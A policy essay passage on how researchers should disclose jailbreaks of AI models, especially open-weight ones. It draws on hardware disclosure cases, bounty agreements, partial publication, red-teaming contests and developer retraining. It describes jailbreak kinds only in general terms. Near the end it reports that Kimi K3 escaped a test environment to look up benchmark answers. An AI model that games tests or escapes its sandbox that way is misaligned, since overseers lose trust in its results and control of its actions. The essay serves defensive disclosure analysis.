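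They demonstrated this in August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, but kept their code private. Nohl told the BBC that he wanted to give the firms that write USB controller software time to work out a response (*Attack code for 'unpatchable' USB flaw released*). SC Magazine's *Researchers release BadUSB code at DerbyCon* reports that he also withheld the code because no easy patch existed for the devices people owned. Publishing it would have helped attackers without giving anyone a fix.

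Less than two months later, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson rebuilt some of the attacks, presented them at another conference and put their code online. Caudill thought that a researcher who claims a flaw exists should "release the material so people can defend against it", and that the public had a right to all of it. FOSS Force (2014) reported that the two also wanted to push manufacturers to act. On this argument, manufacturers who hear about a flaw only in a conference talk can wait for attention to fade, but working code online makes it hard for them to call the danger theoretical.

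Both teams held something back, but they disagreed over how much. Caudill (2014) writes in *On The Ethics of BadUSB* that he and Wilson released two changes to the existing software for one controller, the Phison 2251-03, and a minimal program of their own for the same chip. The release was narrow, since the flaw affects many kinds of USB device. Webroot Community's *Source code for critical USB firmware exploit posted on GitHub* (2014) reports that Caudill and Wilson were hesitant to release more severe attacks.

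Nohl's silence lasted only a few weeks because he had told a conference audience what to look for, much as Householder and colleagues warned when they advised finders against teasing flaws. The delay might have helped more if manufacturers had been ready to use it, but his embargo had no agreed end and no list of makers who had promised to act. A finder who announces a model flaw in a talk but withholds the method should expect someone to reconstruct it before long.

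### checkm8: no notice at all

On 27 September 2019 a researcher who goes by axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the code that an iPhone runs first when it starts. Apple writes that code permanently into the processor, so no update can change it. iPhones from the 4S to the X and many iPads had the flaw. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions.

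The release gave Apple no time to prepare, but Apple could not have repaired those phones even with more time. axi0mX said that the work started from a change Apple made to related code in 2018, and that other researchers had probably noticed the change too. A long embargo would have kept quiet a flaw that several people may already have known about.

Researchers and hobbyists gained the most. Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit* notes that they had lacked this kind of access to Apple's devices for almost a decade. Investigators gained too. SalvationData's *Understanding the Checkm8* (2025), from a company that sells forensic tools, describes using the attack to extract data from phones.

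The people at risk were those whose phones could be stolen, searched at a border or taken by a jealous partner. Schneier, summarising an interview with the exploit's finder in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*, wrote that the attacker had to have the phone in hand and repeat the attack each time the phone restarted. According to Trend Micro, the attacker also needed the phone's PIN to steal the owner's data.

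Publication without notice also caused confusion. The security company Malwarebytes published its analysis, *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019), on the day the attack came out and corrected it twice that day. One correction explained that the attack did not permanently alter the phone, and the other made clear that nobody could carry it out over the internet. Those were the two most useful facts for a worried owner. A day's warning to a few analysts would have let them get both right from the start, with almost no burden on the finder.

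### The cases compared

| Case | Private warning | What warned parties could do for existing devices | Harm traced to publication | Effect on later products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIFARE Classic | Government, maker and card operator, seven months before the details | Watch for fraud, block cards, add door checks | Some free travel, mostly from 2011 | Operators moved to stronger chips |
| Megamos Crypto | Chip maker, nine months before the planned date | Replace parts in each car | None clearly | Unclear |
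| BadUSB | No agreed warning period; public talk, then code within two months | Very little | None clearly | Unclear |
| checkm8 | None | Nothing to the faulty code | None clearly, though investigators use it | Newer iPhones already lacked the flaw |

Early notice helped most when the warned party controlled another safeguard that an attacker had to get past. Trans Link had its central computer, the London authority ran daily tests, and ministries could guard their doors. A component maker, such as the Megamos chip's manufacturer, could mostly just change its future products.

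Publication did not set off an immediate wave of crime in any of the four cases, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks because only the transport operators had a system that counted attacks. A driver whose car is stolen cannot tell whether the thief used published research, and a company infected through a USB stick may never learn whose code was on it. The blanks in the table are partly due to the lack of such systems in the other cases.

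The effect on later products is clearest for MIFARE. NXP released a more secure replacement, the Mifare Plus, in March 2008, according to Computable. This was within days of the Radboud announcement, so NXP must have designed it earlier. But customers did choose differently after the disclosure. Trans Link picked a new platform that uses a public security algorithm, which outsiders can examine, instead of NXP's secret one. The iPhone case shows no such effect, because CERT/CC lists only chips up to the A11 as affected, and Apple had already been selling phones with a newer chip for a year.

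### Where the comparison with public weights breaks down

The Dutch fare card is the closest parallel to the researcher's jailbreak, because the cardholder wanted to exploit the flaw and someone else bore the loss. Trans Link could still act because a doctored card was useless until its owner used it on the transport network, just as a jailbreak sent to an inference provider has to pass through machines the provider controls. The false check-in written at home is more like a jailbreak on a self-hosted copy, since it left no trace in the operator's records. Even then, Trans Link could plan to close the gap by changing the conductors' devices, but no one can place a similar check between a self-hoster and his own computer.

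Chips also wear out or expire. Trans Link planned to replace each card after its normal five-year life, and ITSO set a deadline for withdrawing the old ones, after which gates can reject them. Someone who wants an iPhone X for its flaw has to find a working one, and fewer remain as phones break. Model weights don't wear out and cost almost nothing to copy, so someone who hears of a flaw years later can still download the old version if any site hosts it.

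Most attacks on chips require physical access. A car thief has to go to the car, and someone using checkm8 has to have the phone in hand. This limits how many victims one attacker can reach in a day, and each attack carries a risk of arrest. But someone with a jailbreak can run it on as many copies of a model as they can pay for, and use the output against people in any country. The modest harm in the four hardware cases is therefore weak support for publishing model flaws quickly.

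Weights also differ from chips because deployers can alter or replace their copies of a model, while Apple's customers could not rewrite the start-up code in their phones. A warning can therefore help a deployer willing to act more than it could have helped an iPhone owner. For the same reason, a published jailbreak gives little new ability to someone who runs their own copy of a model, whereas checkm8 gave hobbyists access to iPhones that they did not otherwise have.

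The delay between disclosure and widespread abuse is the part of the hardware record that applies least to AI models. Before Dutch travellers could exploit the flaw, someone had to turn the research into a simple program, and they needed a €30 reader to use it. That took about three years from the first announcement in Berlin. A jailbreak is often text that anyone can paste into a chat window, so the delay for a model flaw could be hours.

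## Choosing between full publication, partial publication and silence

The researcher has warned the companies she could find and given them a date, but when it comes she still has to decide how much to publish. She can release the prompts and code that make the jailbreak work, announce the jailbreak without them, or publish nothing. Strangers can use a published jailbreak far sooner than a published chip flaw, so each detail she adds matters more.

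### The case for publishing everything

Supporters of full publication in AI took most of their arguments from software security. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, researchers who built similar models objected. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) collects their reasons. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat. Zellers argued that malicious people could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders need to know what an attack looks like. Two master's students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's delay was futile.

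Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he wrote that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. He reached the same conclusion from opposite premises, so his argument deserves some suspicion. Even the Grover team made researchers request its larger weights by email for several months before releasing them to everyone.

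*Securing AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the fullest argument about disclosing flaws in models, as opposed to releasing the models themselves. The report, which predates ChatGPT, starts from the premise that a patch for a machine-learning system often fixes only part of the flaw and is expensive or greatly reduces performance. Vendors may therefore be unable or unwilling to fix a flaw, leaving the people who run the system to protect themselves, much like those who kept Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it.

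CSET therefore recommended that finders write their disclosures for users and security managers as well as for vendors, who are the main audience at present, and that they give priority to working exploits. Companies adapt models to their own purposes, so two versions of the same model may not share a flaw. The surest way to find out whether a version has the flaw is to try the attack, whereas the owner of an ordinary program can check for a bug without attacking it.

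Both recommendations fit downloadable models well, but CSET's reassurance about the risk is outdated. CSET described exploits against machine learning as brittle and prone to failure, and considered them more useful as warnings than as threats. Its examples of obstacles to an attacker were changing light, noisy data transmission and extra sensors. None of these hinders someone typing into a model on their own computer, and the 2023 jailbreaks of Zou and colleagues transferred even to closed models.

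Users can also do a lot without the attack prompts. A hospital choosing a model, for example, only needs to know which models fail, on what kinds of request, how often, and which filter helps. A company that has fine-tuned the model does need the test, which the researcher can't publish without revealing the technique. She can instead announce the flaw and offer the test to companies that ask for it. The announcement also helps her reach deployers she had no list of, because the worried ones will write to her. Some fraudsters will write too, so a coordinator should check who is asking.

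Full publication can also lead to a lawsuit against the finder. In July 2026, a judge in a trade secrets lawsuit ordered a researcher's exploit for an "unpatchable" iPhone flaw taken offline, according to *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026).

### Agreements that forbid publication

Another argument for publishing is that secrecy mostly protects companies' reputations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make this argument about programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's forbids them to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows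 participants to tell another company that a jailbreak also works on that company's model.

The words "even resolved ones" are the best evidence for their charge. If the duty of secrecy were meant only to keep a jailbreak from criminals until engineers had blocked it, the duty could end then. Companies also grade the severity of the jailbreaks they receive, often by unpublished rules, and like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a legal motive. Scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. This is a reason a company might bury a report, but it isn't evidence that any company has done so.

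One argument for the agreements is that someone who has extracted instructions for a weapon holds material that should not circulate, even after the company has blocked the method used to get it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and oppose posting powerful jailbreaks on social media. They want agreements that in effect allow partial publication. Harmful outputs and full prompts would stay secret, but the finder could describe the work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. The finder could also tell governments and other affected companies.

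If nobody can fix the copies of a downloadable model, a promise that a finder may speak "after a fix" never takes effect. She should therefore not sign an agreement about public weights unless it sets a date after which she may speak. She may also be wise to ask what happens to her finding if the company rejects it. When OpenAI ran a programme for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that a participant whose report the company rejected had no recourse and was still bound to silence.

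Contracts that demand permanent silence can also backfire. Anthropic has written that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Other researchers refuse to sign and post their findings on X. The least careful people may therefore be the ones who publish in full.

### The case for publishing nothing

The simplest reason for silence is that attackers can use a published flaw in public weights for as long as copies circulate. Shevlane and Dafoe give the reasoning behind this, although they wrote about AI research in general.

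Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The help to defenders depends on whether publication tells them anything new, how many more people would then work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

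The case for publishing a flaw is strong in software. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can install itself over the internet, and hackers would probably have found the bug anyway. The case is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The case is weaker still in nuclear engineering, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

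Shevlane and Dafoe considered AI more like locks than software. AI misuse often exploits human habits that can't be patched, such as trust in a familiar voice, which criminals exploited when they faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Tools for detecting AI output also have limits. When the Grover team filtered out the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

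They also reject a common excuse for publishing, which is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt. For the researcher with the jailbreak, this means that publishing is easier to justify if fraudsters are likely to find it themselves, but not if another academic is likely to publish it. The rule makes sense for a journal or a conference, because many people follow its policy. It is harder to accept for one person who knows that a rival's paper is coming out on Tuesday, because her silence after that would protect nobody.

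### What has changed since 2020

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly discussed research that creates a new ability, such as generating text. A jailbreak is a weakness in something that already exists, so it is more like a software bug. Outsiders are also more likely to find a jailbreak than they were to invent GPT-2, which weakens this part of the case for silence. Automated methods for finding jailbreaks have been public since at least 2023, and several people stumbled on the ChatGPT data-extraction trigger within a month of Nasr's team finding it.

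The argument about repair is stronger than they made it. They gave a website as an example of a system that one party can fix centrally, and a closed model works the same way. Downloaded weights are more like their example of locks, which someone has to replace door by door. Models hosted by inference providers fall in between.

CSET and Shevlane and Dafoe start from nearly the same fact, that AI systems are hard to patch, but give opposite advice because they imagine different victims. CSET's users run the system and suffer when it fails, so telling them more helps them protect themselves. In Shevlane and Dafoe's examples the victim is somebody else, such as an employee deceived over the telephone, who gains little from learning how the technique works. A researcher can sort her own findings the same way. Hidden text that hijacks a company's assistant belongs with CSET's cases, while a jailbreak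 that helps a fraudster write to pensioners belongs with Shevlane and Dafoe's.

Shevlane and Dafoe stress that a poor score in their framework isn't enough to rule out publication, because they left out every benefit of publishing other than security. If the researcher says nothing, buyers keep choosing the faulty model and no outsider can check whether the companies she warned acted.

Researchers who withhold details do not always send private warnings instead. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on programs that use language models to attack computers. Half released their code or prompts and half withheld them. In each half, only four of the 27 papers disclosed the weaknesses they had found, restricted access to their materials or gave defenders advice specific to language models. If general security advice is also counted, the number rises to 11 among the papers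 that released material and seven among those that withheld it. These papers cover attack tools rather than flaws in models, and some teams may have sent warnings that they did not mention. Still, the figures are evidence against treating withholding as a sign of care.

### Publishing part of a finding

Partial publication is meant to warn users without showing attackers how to carry out the attack. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) shows one way to do this. Dominik Schwarz, an independent researcher, studied how language models come to act on text they should not have trusted. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek model and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that he ran on his own machine. He contacted the affected providers and then sorted his material into two sets.

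| | Public set | Restricted set |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Test procedure, edited prompts, scoring rules, summary figures, notes on what he removed | Full transcripts, including the passages he removed elsewhere |
| Who gets it | Anyone | Peer reviewers, under confidentiality, and affected providers |
| Purpose | Lets readers judge the method and the size of the problem | Lets reviewers verify the results, and providers repair their systems and retest them |

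Where a model had written something close to a working attack, Schwarz replaced the dangerous parts, such as file paths and system commands, with placeholders. He kept the order of the steps because it shows how the failure unfolds, though this also helps attackers. An experienced programmer could probably fill in many of the blanks, but a beginner could not. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the edits shrink the Goldilocks zone by excluding the least skilled attackers.

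Schwarz's division also leaves some people out. A small company that runs Phi-3-mini in its own product is neither a peer reviewer nor, in the usual sense, a provider, so it would not get access automatically under his rules. For a model with public weights, the researcher would need to add a third group, made up of hosts and deployers who can show that they run the model.

*ADVERSA* (2026) reports tests of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It describes the general kinds of framing that got past their safeguards but leaves out the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. The author notified none of the companies, reasoning that these kinds of framing were already well known. But if the exact prompts would give attackers a practical advantage, which is the stated reason for withholding them, they would also have been useful to the companies.

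Partial publication can be very short. On 30 April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The institute added that experts had needed six hours to develop it, in a passage quoted in evidencetrail's *The Fix Was In*. From those two facts, a buyer or an official can judge roughly how strong the safeguards are. An attacker can also learn that a day's work might be enough, but not where to begin. Someone who finds a flaw in a model with public weights could publish the same two kinds of fact on the first day of an embargo with little risk, provided she leaves out which part of the model's behaviour she exploited.

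### Proving what was withheld

Readers of a partial publication have to trust the finder about what was withheld. As a partial remedy, Schwarz offers reviewers and affected providers a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the restricted archive without revealing them.

The researcher could make one as follows. She takes her archive *m*, adds a long random string *r*, and runs both through a hash function *H*, a standard procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code:

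c = H(r, m)

A common function such as SHA-256 produces a 64-character code. Changing a single letter of the archive produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another archive with the same code or to work backwards from the code to the archive. She hands out *c* now. When a reviewer later receives *r* and *m*, he runs them through the same function, and if he gets *c*, he knows that she has not altered the archive since. She needs the random string because a jailbreak may be only a sentence or two, and without the string somebody could test guesses against the code until one matched.

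If she posts *c* publicly on the day she writes to the developer, she can also prove later that she had the finding by then. She then doesn't need to rush into print for fear that somebody else will get the credit, and the developer can't claim that she added her worst examples after the argument started.

A commitment cannot show that the results are true, because a finder can commit to invented transcripts. A reviewer can detect the invention by rerunning the restricted prompts. For Schwarz's results, a reviewer could do this at any time on Phi-3-mini, whose weights are public, but on GPT-4o only while OpenAI keeps the same version running.

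### A contest built on publication

On 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it opened a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to find new flaws in the smaller one. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), the prize fund was $500,000. Teams had three weeks to submit up to five issues each, with an explanation of how they had found them and enough detail for others to reproduce them. Judges from OpenAI and other laboratories weighed the severity and breadth of the harm, novelty and reproducibility. The contest also rewarded teams that shared their tools. According to an event listing, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, teams were to upload their findings as separate datasets, and one aim was to help the open-source community.

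This arrangement suits a downloadable model. Entrants and judges could each work on an identical copy, and the smaller model runs on most laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a student could take part. Keeping the entries secret would not have helped anyone repair the copies already downloaded.

The contest also followed a worst-case test. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, said that before the release his team had trained the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting models were still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level. If that result is sound, a jailbreak that only gets around the model's refusals is unlikely to unlock much more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the result would not carry over to a more capable model. But developers should have this sort of evidence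 before inviting the public to publish attacks.

*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, reports that the challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries. Ten teams won, according to Holistic AI (2025), a company that was on one of the winning teams and received $50,000. Its entry compared testing a model alone with testing it as part of an agent, a system that takes actions on its own. An MCML team's entry examined weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model reasoning about its rules.

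In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner describes an entry showing that gpt-oss could mistake user-supplied text for its own reasoning about policy. The same weakness appeared in the closed model o4-mini, for which an ordinary embargo would have made sense. Organisers of future contests should ask entrants to test their findings on closed models where the terms allow it, and let them privately report any that carry over before publishing them.

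The contest results are weak evidence of how much harm the model does. Six hundred entries of up to five issues each could contain about 3,000 claims, but many may describe the same weakness, and nobody ran the same contest on a comparable model. Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the prizes were for "novel" flaws, so an old jailbreak that thousands of people use every day would have earned little. The judges scored how bad a flaw could be, but had no figures on how often anyone exploited it.

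Contest entries written in three weeks are also first drafts. ndurner, who won an honourable mention, later announced a longer technical report to clarify and extend the original. Anyone who cites an entry as proof that a model is unsafe should check whether the author has since revised the entry.

### Pliny's two choices

Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker who uses that name online, made two different choices in July 2026. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he publicised a way around its safeguards before the company released the weights. About a week later, he said he had a method that worked on all major models and would be hard to patch, but he kept it to himself. He did so partly because he feared governments would ban models, as had nearly happened to Claude Fable 5 a month earlier.

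The Fable case gave him some grounds for worry. Goodman reported in *US government's clashes with AI pioneers over national security* that on 13 June the US authorities ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and its public counterpart Fable 5, and that Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. On 26 June the authorities let a small group of American organisations have Mythos 5 back, but not Fable 5. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other models could do the same. If a weak jailbreak could lead to every customer losing access, a strong one that worked everywhere might have far worse consequences.

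But a published jailbreak does not always have that effect. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. In the same week the US government lifted its restrictions on that model and OpenAI released it to the public. Officials may react differently to a jailbreaker who posts a working method but lacks the institute's official standing.

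The two flaws also called for different treatment. With Kimi K3, as with K3.1 Pro three months later, a warning was far more useful before the weights were released than after. A private message would have given that warning without alerting attackers, though publicity was hard to ignore.

The second method worked on closed models, whose developers could at least try to block it for all their users. Withholding it from the public is easy to defend, especially if it is as hard to patch as he said, but withholding it from the developers would be much harder to defend. The fear of a ban does not justify that, since a private report need not lead to press coverage. He could also have posted a cryptographic commitment to the method. Outsiders have only his word that it works everywhere, and other jailbreakers know that there is something to look for.

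### Matching the publication to the flaw

The table below combines these arguments with the threshold from the worked example, that publication makes sense once its benefits exceed the harm it adds. The researcher should use the first row that fits the flaw she found. The rows start with the cases where a mistake would do the most lasting damage and end with those where publication adds least.

| The flaw | Publish | Keep back | Reconsider when |
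|---|---|---|---|
| Could help someone kill many people | At most that it exists, after developers and governments know | Technique, prompts and outputs, with no end date | Attackers start using it and defenders need more detail |
| Is in a model whose weights are not out yet | Nothing while the developer is working on a fix; that it exists, if the developer doesn't answer and the release is close | The technique | The weights come out |
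| Is already public or in wide use | Everything that helps defenders, at once | Ready-made prompts, if the public version is harder to use | An easy version is circulating anyway |
| Also works on closed models | Nothing until their developers have acted or the agreed date passes; then use the rows below | The technique, except from those developers | Someone else publishes |
| Harms the people who use the model | Effect, affected versions and safeguards on the agreed date; the test some weeks later | The test, until then, except from companies that show they run the model | Attacks begin, or most large deployers are protected |
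| Helps people misuse hosted copies against others | Effect, success rate, affected versions and useful filters | Prompts and code, except from hosts and reviewers; post a commitment | Many attackers have found it themselves |
| Helps only people who run their own copies | Everything, if versions without refusals already give the same help | Prompts and code, if they do not | Such versions catch up |

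## Using the finding to improve the next model

The developer can use the researcher's private report to change the next model, whatever she decides to publish. That model may be a corrected version released a month later or a new one released a year later.

### From report to training run

The developer's engineers first reproduce the jailbreak on the exact version the researcher named. They then look for its cause, which determines what they have to change and how long that will take.

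Some flaws come from the small text files that accompany the weights, which hold the default system message and the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's download page, on 29 January the company removed the default system message, which could confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour, and replaced an incorrect marker in the template. Neither fix required retraining, but people who already had the files needed to notice the change and download them again.

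Other flaws come from the later stages of training, in which the developer teaches the model how to respond and what to refuse. The researcher's jailbreak probably exploits a flaw of this kind. The engineers can add requests like hers to the training data, each paired with the refusal the model should have given, and repeat those stages on the same underlying model.

A flaw can also come from the text a model was first trained on. If a model can give dangerous instructions because it has read them, teaching it to refuse leaves the knowledge in place. Removing the text and training a new model is a more lasting repair. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially about hazardous biology, out of the training text for gpt-oss before training it, using filters it had already used for GPT-4o. But training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. A developer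 is unlikely to repeat that for one jailbreak, so the repair will probably have to wait for the next model it was already going to train.

Outsiders can seldom help with this tracing. NVIDIA lists the size of Kimi K3's training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. The researcher can examine the public weights, but only Moonshot can check whether a behaviour comes from something in the data.

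After changing the training, the engineers should add the researcher's examples to the tests they run before every later release. They should also publish a list of affected versions, including compressed copies and related models trained in the same way, and say which versions they have not tested.

Cattell and colleagues mention redefining the model's purpose as another way to deal with a flaw. An honest exclusion in the model card helps a deployer avoid the risky use, but a developer can also use an exclusion to dismiss an embarrassing report, so the researcher should compare the successor's card with the old one.

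### What the finder has to supply

A provider can build a filter from a handful of examples, but changing a model's training requires more of them, because the engineers need to know how widely the failure extends and need a baseline to compare the next model with. Cattell and colleagues would accept a report with a single sample but let the vendor reject it on statistical grounds or ask for more data.

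The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If the jailbreak works in 10 of 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so a successor that it works on in 8 of 20 may be no better. If it works in 250 of 500, the range narrows to about 46% to 54%, and a drop to 40% in the successor would be a real improvement.

An entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), has most of what a developer would need to repeat a test of whether a Moonshot model reproduces excerpts from its training documents. It gives the exact version (Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905), the hosting company (Together AI), the name of the automated test and the result, 76 out of 256. But the description refers to a count of failures, while the 76 appears in a column headed "Passed". Moonshot would have to rerun the test to be sure whether its model failed 30% or 70% of the time.

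The researcher's examples of the jailbreak should vary in subject, length and language, or the engineers may teach the next model to refuse only one kind of request. She should add harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak, so the engineers can check whether the next model has started refusing those too. She can leave out the dangerous answers, since the engineers need only the request and a note that the released model complied.

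She should also name the versions on which the jailbreak failed. If it works on one release and not on the one before, the engineers can look at what they changed in between.

### How to tell whether the developer learned from it

The engineers may use her examples for both training and testing, as Cattell and colleagues suggest. But they have to keep the two sets separate, because a model can learn to refuse the requests it was trained on and still comply with a slightly different one.

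The researcher can hold back some examples to check whether the developer has removed the weakness or only trained the next model on the examples she reported. If she has 300, she might send the developer 200, keep 100, and post a cryptographic commitment to the 100 so that nobody can later accuse her of picking harder ones. When the next model comes out, she tries both sets on it. If the 200 no longer work but many of the 100 still do, the developer has trained on her examples without removing the weakness. She should run the test on the downloaded weights, because a hosted copy might have a filter that blocks the examples.

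Even if the next model resists the jailbreak in every test, the jailbreak may still work occasionally. If its true success rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The researcher who found the flaw, or a coordinator, can repeat the test on each later release. For public weights, the number of models released with the flaw after the developer learned of it would be a better statistic to publish than the time to fix, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The developer controls this number, and it counts each new set of faulty weights that nobody can recall.

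### Whether to stay silent until the successor arrives

If the developer asks the researcher to keep the jailbreak secret until the successor is ready, the wait depends on whether the repair needs a new underlying model. Moonshot took only about three months to go from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro because it kept the same underlying model and trained it further. A repair that needs a new one could take a year or more.

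If the researcher publishes the technique before the next model is released, attackers will try it on that model the day it comes out. If the developer hasn't finished the repair, or has put a commercial deadline ahead of it, the new weights would be released with a publicly known flaw, and the harm would be greater than before if the new model is more capable. Publishing also puts the researcher's examples online, where they can enter training data and spoil later tests.

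However, while she waits for one company, several others may release open-weight models with the same weakness, and those copies are also permanent. She can warn the developers she knows, but publication also reaches those she has never heard of. A developer can postpone or cancel a successor, so an embargo tied to its release may never end.

Developers would meet part of this objection if they shared findings privately with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to share jailbreak data and remedies routinely, as they say happens with crash data from self-driving vehicles. Their clearinghouse could also host collections of examples for training filters. Developers could use the same examples to train successor models, though only those who took part would benefit.

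The worked example from the choice of embargo gives a rough idea of when the wait is worthwhile. Once the filters were running, publication added 5.46 units of harm a day. If the successor lacks the flaw and a share *m* of the harmful use moves to it, publication adds only

5.46 × (1 − m)

A researcher who puts the daily benefit of publication at 5 units would never have published in the original example. With the successor, she can publish once about 8% of the harmful use has moved. At 3 units, she would have to wait until 45% had moved. Above 5.46 units, she has no reason to wait for the successor, because publication was already worthwhile when the filters arrived.

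The calculation assumes that attackers will move to the successor, but they may be the last users to switch. The researcher should therefore agree to a longer embargo only if the developer names a release date and lets her test the candidate model before then. In return, she can withhold the technique until the release date, but still tell the public on the original disclosure date that the flaw exists.

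### Google's objection to disclosure programmes

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools built into its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that the work need not take long, pointing to the methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks at once. They also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. A separate form covers content that breaks the law in the user's country, and Google warns that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Neither tool has a place to describe how a jailbreak works.

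The two sides seem to have different repairs in mind. A filter can block a class of jailbreaks quickly, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on hosted models. Making a model resist them without a filter takes new training, and Google's description is more accurate for that repair. Google also publishes the open-weight Gemma models, for which new training is the only repair that does not depend on whoever hosts the model.

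A slow repair is a poor reason to refuse reports. If engineers need months to fix a flaw, they gain more from hearing about it early, ideally before they settle the training data for the next model. Google could reasonably object to a 90-day deadline for fixes, but a programme can accept reports without promising a fix. The thumbs-down button in Google's products also doesn't help someone who finds a flaw while running Gemma on her own computer.

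### What Moonshot changed in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published an unusually direct comparison of what happens when a developer changes a later model in response to a known risk. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software as it received more training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both before the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

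Moonshot then compared the released model with a build that kept the security material. In its test, the model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for two other models.

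| Model | Tasks solved | The same share out of 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference. All four percentages exactly fit a test of 21 tasks, but they could also fit one of 42 or 63. If there were 21, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be chance.

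The effect, if real, is small. The unfiltered build improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model can still carry out most of the attacks in the test. The comparison also doesn't measure how much of the lost skill someone could restore by training the public weights on security material again.

Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that nobody else is checking. The test is Moonshot's own, and The Indian Express reported that nobody had independently verified the results.

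The removal was a response to the general risk of misuse. Neither Maier nor The Indian Express cites an outsider's report as the reason, although outsiders had been examining K3. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found K3 better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in that field as of June 2026. Constantin recalls that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, but she does not say that this led to the removal.

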